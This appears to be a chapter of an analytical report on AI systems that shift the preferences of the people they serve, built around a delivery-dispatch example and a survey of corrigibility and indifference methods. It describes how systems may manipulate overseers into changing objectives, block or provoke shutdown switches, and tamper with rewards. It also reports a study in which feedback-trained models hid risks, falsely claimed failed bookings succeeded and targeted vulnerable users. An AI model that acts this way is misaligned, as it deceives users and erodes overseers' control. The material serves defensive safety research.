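Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue against aiming for no influence on people's preferences. People form preferences partly by using tools and talking to others, they argue, so an AI system used every day will inevitably affect what its users want. They call preventing this "an implausible goal" and criticize ParetoUD for being so cautious that it would often recommend doing nothing.

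They instead propose that a system should try to improve the person's well-being within five limits. It should avoid setting short-term wants against deeper values and avoid outcomes the person would later regret. It should also limit how much the person's preferences change, avoid worsening factual errors that shape those preferences, and keep the person's options open when it is unsure what they want.

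The fourth limit helps with the cases of Bob and Diana. Kanwal and Tran model beliefs separately from preferences, so they can represent that conspiracy theories make Bob's beliefs less accurate, while exercise doesn't make Diana's less accurate. The second limit gives less protection because it relies on the person's final preferences, and Bob would not regret what happened once he is a conspiracy theorist.

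The limit on changing preferences compares the person's expected preferences under the system with those under some baseline policy. If the baseline for the delivery firm is a fully punctual service, a deliberately late week raises the chance of speed mode from 4% to 69%, which a limit of 10 percentage points would forbid. Under the human dispatcher whom the system replaced, half of all deliveries were late and the chance of a switch was 23%. If that is the baseline, the same limit would forbid a punctual service, because its 4% chance differs from the baseline by 19 points.

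Kanwal and Tran also want to restrict how quickly preferences change, but their formula restricts the distance from the baseline at any one time, so a system could move someone the whole permitted distance in a single step. A designer who wants to limit speed should restrict how much that distance grows from one step to the next.

The proposal is a sketch that nobody has tested on users, and Kanwal and Tran say that the baseline, the limits and the ways of measuring them all involve value judgements. ParetoUD also needs a baseline, but it doesn't require anyone to decide how much influence is too much. ParetoUD, the more cautious approach, seems better when the system could change someone's values in ways they currently object to. But a dispatch system's ordinary work affects the firm's mode every week, so some rule for acceptable influence is hard to avoid.

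### What an operator's formal authority settles

In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice wants to protect her health, so she tells her assistant to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Both instructions are hers, and no rule establishes whether the first can override the second.

An organisation often has such rules. The delivery firm's board outranks a warehouse supervisor, and the board's later decisions replace its earlier ones. Pettigrew suggests treating a person as "a corporate entity" made up of selves with different values, but a real company has procedures for deciding which member speaks for it and when.

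The board can use these procedures to decide on the ten-week commitment. It can compare the commitment's expected value under both modes and make a decision that remains valid after the firm enters speed mode, so the system doesn't need to weigh the modes itself. The system should tell the board that it forecasts a switch after four weeks, since the board may not have considered one, but it should not sign for B based on that forecast alone.

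Formal authority therefore settles much of the question of which mode's evaluation counts for an organisation, a question that the law and the organisation's rules leave open for Alice. The result may still be bad, since a board can commit its successors to a ten-year contract that they will hate, much as Derek's early ambition can commit him to poetry. Authority may also be unclear, for instance when a chief executive and a board give conflicting orders.

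A valid change of objective does not settle whether the system's influence on that change was acceptable. Suppose the system makes a week of deliveries late, and the board responds by voting to put speed first. The vote is valid and the system should now serve the new objective, but it should not have caused the change. If its reward increases after the vote, a system that follows the board's current instructions has an incentive to manipulate the board into changing them. The board can forbid this in advance, but only if its members know that the system could influence them and can find out whether it has.

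## Protecting the switch from manipulation

The board can order the dispatch system not to push the firm into a new mode, but this is weak protection while the system still gets more utility after a switch. Outsiders might also fake an announcement that speed now comes first, or alter the answers from which the system learns what makes the firm switch.

### Where an attack can enter

| Threat | Part of the model it reaches | How it would show |
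|---|---|---|
| The system causes or blocks a switch because it gains | The experiences that feed the transition utilities | Service is unusually good or bad just when a switch would change the system's reward |
| An outsider forges the signal of a switch | The belief over modes | The system changes mode, but managers' own choices stay the same and the firm has no record of a decision |
| Someone alters the feedback | The learned transition weights | Real switches stop following the events that should predict them, and managers do not recognise some recorded answers |

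When the system causes a switch, the model stays accurate because the firm has moved to speed mode and chooses as the model predicts. The alarms for a stale reward therefore don't go off, so engineers have to examine the weeks before the switch, for example by checking whether traffic and the state of the vans explain the late deliveries.

Suppose a forged message makes the system certain that the firm is in speed mode. The firm is still in economy mode, so its next choices contradict that belief. With a 10% weekly chance of a switch, one choice of A lowers the probability of speed mode to 55%, and a second lowers it to 14%. This correction works only if managers still make some choices themselves and the designer lets those choices override an announcement.

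Altered feedback causes harm later. Suppose the false answers convince the system that late deliveries don't affect the firm's mode. After a week with every delivery late, the system would put the chance of speed mode at 10% instead of 69%. If the firm then picked B, that estimate would rise to 45% instead of 94%, and the system would keep running A.

### Compensation payments

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) argues against an obvious remedy for the first threat, penalising the system for manipulation, because a penalty leaves the motive in place. A system that still gains from influencing people has reason to search for methods that the penalty's definition of manipulation does not cover.

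A compensation payment removes the motive instead. The idea goes back to Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, who imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turned against people. A capable AI would try to control the detonator or the guard, unless its designers could make it indifferent to the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, give a formula for a system whose reward function changes partway through its work. At the change, the system receives

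$$C = V_{\text{old}} - V_{\text{new}}$$

where V_old is the most it could have expected to earn from then on under the old reward, and V_new is what it now expects to earn under the new one.

In the earlier example of deliberate lateness, an arbitrary constant made speed mode worth 4 points a week to the system and economy mode worth 3. Suppose the system makes every delivery late for a week, and the firm switches to speed mode with five weeks left. The old reward would have brought 5 × 3 = 15 points over those weeks and the new one will bring 5 × 4 = 20, so the payment is 15 − 20 = −5. The system therefore gets 15 points from those weeks whether or not the firm switches. It also loses 3 points in the late week, so lateness earns 15 points in total and punctual service earns 18.

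If the constant is c instead of 1, the payment is 15 − 5(3 + c) = −5c. The engineers therefore don't need to know the constant, which no number of comparisons could have revealed. If the constant favours economy mode, the payment is positive and the system has no incentive to block the switch.

The same rule can handle a firm that switches back. If the firm returns to economy after two weeks, with three weeks left, the second payment is 12 − 9 = 3. The total over the five weeks is then −5 + 8 + 3 + 9 = 15 points, as before.

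Armstrong and O'Rourke's example is a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. Half the guests are adults, and each guest has a two-in-three chance of appearing to be in their true age group. The robot loses a point if it asks for identification, or if a human check, which happens 1% of the time, reveals a mistake. It gains a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. Judging guests by appearance would earn it about 0.50 points per guest, but giving everyone a wristband would earn 0.99. With a compensating reward between the two jobs, the best policy is to give wristbands only to guests who look old enough.

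The utility adjustment has to be based on the system's own forecast. If engineers calculate it for five weeks of work but the system forecasts ten, a switch is worth 10 extra points and the adjustment removes only half of them.

### What an indifferent system neglects

Soares and colleagues prove that a system with this kind of compensating term will not give up anything to preserve its ability to do well after the switch. In their example, a system with a shutdown button writes the software for heavy machinery on a construction project. If making the machines respond to the button takes any extra effort, the system will not do it.

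The delivery example shows why. Suppose the fast vans need a service that would lose the firm 0.1 points this week. Without it, the best schedule in speed mode will earn 2 points a week instead of 4. With five weeks left, V_new falls from 20 to 10, and the payment rises from −5 to 5. The system gets 15 points either way, so it skips the service to avoid losing 0.1 points. It also has no reason to repair a broken link that managers use to announce a switch.

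The system may even have a reason to remove the link. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) points out that a system might find a slightly better use for a shutdown button's hardware. A compensating reward that accounts only for what happens after the system reaches the button does not cancel that benefit.

Soares and colleagues also found an incentive to "manage the news". In their example, a coin toss earns the system 10 points for heads and nothing for tails, or 5 on average. Their compensatory reward for a switch equals the average reward in the cases where nobody presses the button. If the system builds a device that presses the button after tails, the button goes unpressed only after heads, so that average rises to 10. A compensatory reward based on what the system knows at the moment of the switch, as in Armstrong and O'Rourke's formula, removes this incentive if the system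 has already seen the coin.

Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that their arrangement "isn't stable", because a system that deleted the payment rule would expect to lose nothing. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full V_new. If the designer subtracts 99% of it, the payment in the delivery example is −4.8, and the system gains 0.2 points from a switch. This gain gives it a small stake in the new mode but is far too little to make up for a late week.

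### Holtman's construction

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) argues that part of the problem comes from how Soares and colleagues model the system. They place the reward function outside the simulated world, where nothing can damage it, so the system has no reason to protect it. Holtman puts the reward function inside the world. A system that plans ahead then has a reason to protect the whole function, including the part that applies after the switch, because damage to the function would change the system's later actions.

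Holtman tested this on a simulated car factory in a 2020 version of the paper. The factory earns 2 points for a petrol car and 1 for an electric car until people press a button to end petrol production, after which each petrol car loses 2 points. At each step, the system can build ten cars, or build nine and use the remaining capacity to lobby people to press the button earlier or later. Without an added reward, it lobbied for delay whenever lobbying had any effect. With an added reward equal to V_old − V_new, it never lobbied, and people pressed the button after six steps, as they would have without interference.

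This still doesn't protect the equipment that the new mode needs. Holtman adds a 10,000-point penalty whenever the reward available after a switch would fall below a set minimum. In one simulation, the factory would lose its ability to build electric cars unless the system gave up one car's worth of production early on. The system did this only when the penalty was included. The penalty applies before the switch and does not depend on when the switch happens, so it creates no incentive to lobby. For the delivery firm, it would keep the fast vans running, but only well enough to reach the minimum.

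A simulated attacker got the system to remove the payment from its own reward function in exchange for six free petrol cars. Holtman then added a penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the reward function, after which the attacker had to offer about 5,000 cars. But a very large penalty could make the system devote too many resources to guarding against remote dangers such as meteorites. It also makes the system vulnerable to blackmail, because the system would give up resources to avert even an unlikely threat to its reward function.

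The compensation term also doesn't cancel a direct benefit from disabling the button. The simulated system would disable the button when doing so raised production by 1%, but not when it lowered production by 1%. Holtman therefore recommends designing the button so that tampering with it takes a lot of resources.

A more basic drawback for a switching utility model is that an indifferent system makes poor use of its forecasts. Just before the button press, Holtman's factory interrupted production to improve its petrol line, and it never used the improvement. Likewise, a dispatch system in economy mode would judge the ten-week commitment only by economy's standards and choose A, even though it forecasts the switch to speed. Designers who want the system to prepare for a switch must specify how much preparation they want, or let the board decide on long commitments.

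### Planning with the current reward

Another approach is to have the system judge all its plans by its current reward function, even for dates when it expects to have a different one. The system then gains nothing by making a week of deliveries late, because it applies economy's scores to the later weeks whatever the firm does. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes two versions that behave very differently.

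One version predicts that its later actions will follow the later reward. Suppose the firm is about to switch with five weeks left. The system predicts that it would then run B, which scores 1 point a week for economy, compared with 3 for A. Judged by economy, the switch would lose 2 points a week, so the system would give up as much as 10 points to prevent it, perhaps by keeping customers' complaints out of its reports.

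The other version plans as if it would keep pursuing the current reward and adopts the new one when it arrives, so it has no reason to cause or prevent a switch.

The paper compares them in a small grid world where a system moves rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function favours rocks. When the system passes the user, the user corrects the reward function. The system can also change the reward function by stepping on certain tiles.

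| System | What it does |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximiser | Changes its reward function to value both, then collects both |
| Current reward, allowing for later changes | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Current reward, ignoring later changes | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds |

These results assume that the reward function does not affect the world directly and that rewards do not depend on which reward function is in use. A dispatch system could violate the first assumption if carriers could see its mode and charged more in speed mode. The system would then gain by hiding or changing the mode. The version that allows for later changes also assumes that reward functions reveal nothing about how the world works. Otherwise, the system might provoke a change to learn from the user's reaction.

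A system that ignores later changes doesn't prepare for them, which is also the drawback of indifference. The paper also considers *counterfactual rewards*, where the system serves the objective that the user would have had if the system had followed some fixed, safe policy. The system can plan for this objective but can't gain by altering it. However, it may ignore a real change that the safe policy would not have led to. For example, if the board votes to switch the firm to speed because the system made late deliveries, and the safe policy would have delivered on time, the system will keep serving economy mode after the vote. Armstrong and O'Rourke, who describe a similar method, say that it is not useful if people want actual control.

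None of this stops a system from falsifying the information its reward depends on. A dispatch system that could mark late parcels as delivered on time might do so under any of these objectives. The firm needs an independent measure, such as customers' reports of when parcels arrived.

### Penalising unnatural changes

A system can also change people's preferences without trying to. The cheap schedule causes late deliveries that push the firm towards speed mode, and an indifferent system does nothing about this side effect. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) instead proposes penalising a system for preference changes that would not have happened without the system.

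The method first trains a model on records of what users saw and chose, to predict how their preferences would develop under a recommender that hasn't been deployed. *Natural* preferences are defined as those users would develop if they saw randomly chosen items. The recommender's objective is the sum of three scores, which measure how much users would value its recommendations under their current, initial and natural preferences. The last two scores act as a penalty because they are low for content that appeals to users only after the recommender has changed their preferences.

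The researchers tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they could observe. The table shows the average total scores when the recommenders trained directly on these users.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans over a long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
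| Plans over a long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, long-horizon planning got the most engagement by shifting users' tastes towards ones that were easier to satisfy. Adding the penalty reduced that engagement by about 30% and kept users' tastes much closer to what they would have been without that influence. Training on the learned user model instead of the users gave similar results. When Carroll and colleagues used that model to evaluate the recommenders, the harmful one scored too high, but the ranking was still correct.

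The researchers designed the environment so that a long-horizon recommender would benefit from changing users. Their method also assumes a known rule connecting preferences to choices. The penalty discourages every departure from the baseline, including changes that users would welcome. The delivery firm would have to choose its own baseline, since a random schedule is not a natural state for a business.

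The table compares how the methods behave when their assumptions hold.

| Method | Rewards causing a switch? | Rewards blocking a switch? | Prepares for a forecast switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation payment | No | No | No, except up to a minimum with Holtman's extra term |
| Current reward, allowing for later changes | No | Yes | Only to limit the loss to the old objective |
| Current reward, ignoring later changes | No | No | No |
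| Counterfactual reward | No | No | Yes, if the safe policy would also have led to it |
| Natural-shift penalty | Less than before | Less than before | Partly |

A compensation payment looks like the best starting point for the dispatch system, because it handles the unknown constant and lets the firm change its mind. It needs Holtman's extra term. A limit on late deliveries would address the side effects more simply than a general penalty on influence.

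### Evidence that trained systems influence people

The arguments so far concern what a perfect planner would do. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether ordinary training produces such behaviour. They repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model had already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all the test situations.

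In one test, users asked for advice about something harmful that they had never done, such as trying a drug. The simulation made users who went ahead enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. This resembles the dispatch system's late week, because the model got better ratings by changing what happened to people. In another test, a booking tool failed and users disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

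The harm could also be selective. When only 2% of users in therapy-like conversations rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. A random check of 50 conversations would miss all of those users 36% of the time. A firm that looked only at managers' average satisfaction could also miss a system that had learned to manipulate one of them.

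The remedies Williams and colleagues tried were only partly effective. Mixing in safety data did little, even when it made up three quarters of the training material. Having another model remove harmful conversations stopped the false booking claims, but the trained model began to talk users out of booking instead. In experiments with conversations of up to ten steps, the behaviour did not get much worse, which the researchers attribute to unstable training.

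All the users in these experiments were simulated. Williams and colleagues cite another 2024 study, by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about whether answers were correct. That supports the general mechanism, though the stakes were lower.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) measured how far a chatbot could move people's opinions in an experiment with 3,160 participants. The chatbot covertly argued against participants' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

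If managers respond the same way, a dispatch assistant that openly argues for speed at one meeting could affect the firm far more than one that slips hints into its weekly reports. The board can at least see open persuasion and ask for the opposing case before it votes. But the experiment measured the effect of arguments on a political opinion. A dispatch system can also change events, for example by causing a week of late deliveries, and this might persuade a board that no chatbot could persuade by argument.

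### Verifying a change of objective

Forged switches are a more familiar security problem. The firm can give authorised managers a private key for signing orders to change the objective, and the system can reject any order without a valid signature. Each order should name the new mode and carry a date and serial number, so that nobody can reuse an old one.

Holtman suggests reversing the signal, so that a control centre regularly sends signed permission to keep using the current reward function and the system treats silence as a press of the button. An attacker then can't keep the system on its old objective by blocking messages. But a network failure would look the same as a decision to switch, so if the delivery firm's system stops receiving permission, it should fall back to scheduling by hand instead of switching to speed mode.

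A signature doesn't protect the switch if someone has stolen the key or a manager signs without authority. For important changes, a second person should confirm the order through a channel the system does not control, such as a phone call to a number already on file. The system should not write the summary this person reads, because it could leave out the reasons against the change.

Language models that take instructions in ordinary conversation often have no signature to check. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, which the company uses in training, operators receive more trust than users do. If a user's message contains unverified text attributed to the operator, Claude should be wary of giving that text more than a user's level of trust. It can be less wary if the text asks it to be more cautious, since it would usually accept that request from a user. This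 rule limits what a forger can unlock, but it gives less guidance on a forged change from economy to speed, because neither schedule is clearly more cautious.

A system can also be too resistant to pressure. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026), a study of open-weight language models, warns that suppressing users' influence can make a model less reliable if the model also stops responding to good reasons. A dispatch system that rejected every report of a new priority would be hard to deceive, but it would keep optimizing an outdated reward.

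A waiting period gives people time to notice a forgery, and the right length depends on what the change puts at risk. Suppose a one-week delay always exposes a forged order, which would otherwise lose the firm 10 points over five weeks, while delaying a genuine order loses 2 points. The delay is then worthwhile only if more than one order in six is forged. If the order would instead commit the firm to a lease that could lose it 100 points, the delay is worthwhile once more than about one order in fifty is forged. So the system should act quickly on a verified change to the weekly schedule but wait before making a long-term commitment.

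Every switch should also leave a record that the system can add to but not edit. The record should include who authorised the change, what evidence the system had, which of the system's own actions could have contributed to the change, and the compensation payment. A payment of −5 means the system would otherwise have gained 5 points from the switch, so auditors can use these payments to decide which switches to examine first. To detect altered feedback, the firm needs a separate copy of managers' answers, from which engineers can refit the transition weights and check whether they match the ones in use.

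These measures can show that the right people made a decision, but not whether the system pushed them into it. The main evidence of whether it did is the record of the system's actions in the weeks before the decision.

### What users can do themselves

People can also resist a system that learns from their behaviour. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) examines what this takes when someone's behaviour does not reflect their interests. In the model, a deliberate part of the mind decides whether to engage with an item, and an impulsive part determines for how long. For example, a person might want calm music while working but get carried away by a favourite singer. The algorithm optimises for total engagement.

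Suppose the singer's songs hold this listener for 10 minutes on average and calm music for 4. If the listener accepts every recommendation, the algorithm gets more listening time by always offering the singer's songs. To make calm music the better offer, the listener has to turn down the singer more than 60% of the time, which brings the average for those songs below 10 × 0.4 = 4 minutes. With each refusal, the listener gives up some enjoyment now in return for better recommendations later.

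Shirali proves that this is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. If they look less far ahead than a critical horizon, the algorithm in effect trains them to serve its objective. This critical horizon can be long, and it also depends on other users, because the algorithm starts from data about all users. It becomes much shorter if users can send a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show that they don't want this kind of item. The signal has to take some effort because the effort shows that the user cares.

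The results are purely mathematical and assume that the algorithm correctly infers users' strategies and that a user's aim stays fixed during a session. For the delivery firm, the equivalent of refusing a song is overriding a schedule whenever it conflicts with the firm's priorities, even in weeks when letting it run would be easier. A button that lets a manager reject the schedule's aim, with a short reason, would take less effort than arranging a replacement each time. It would also give the system clearer evidence than an override, which might only mean a van had broken down.
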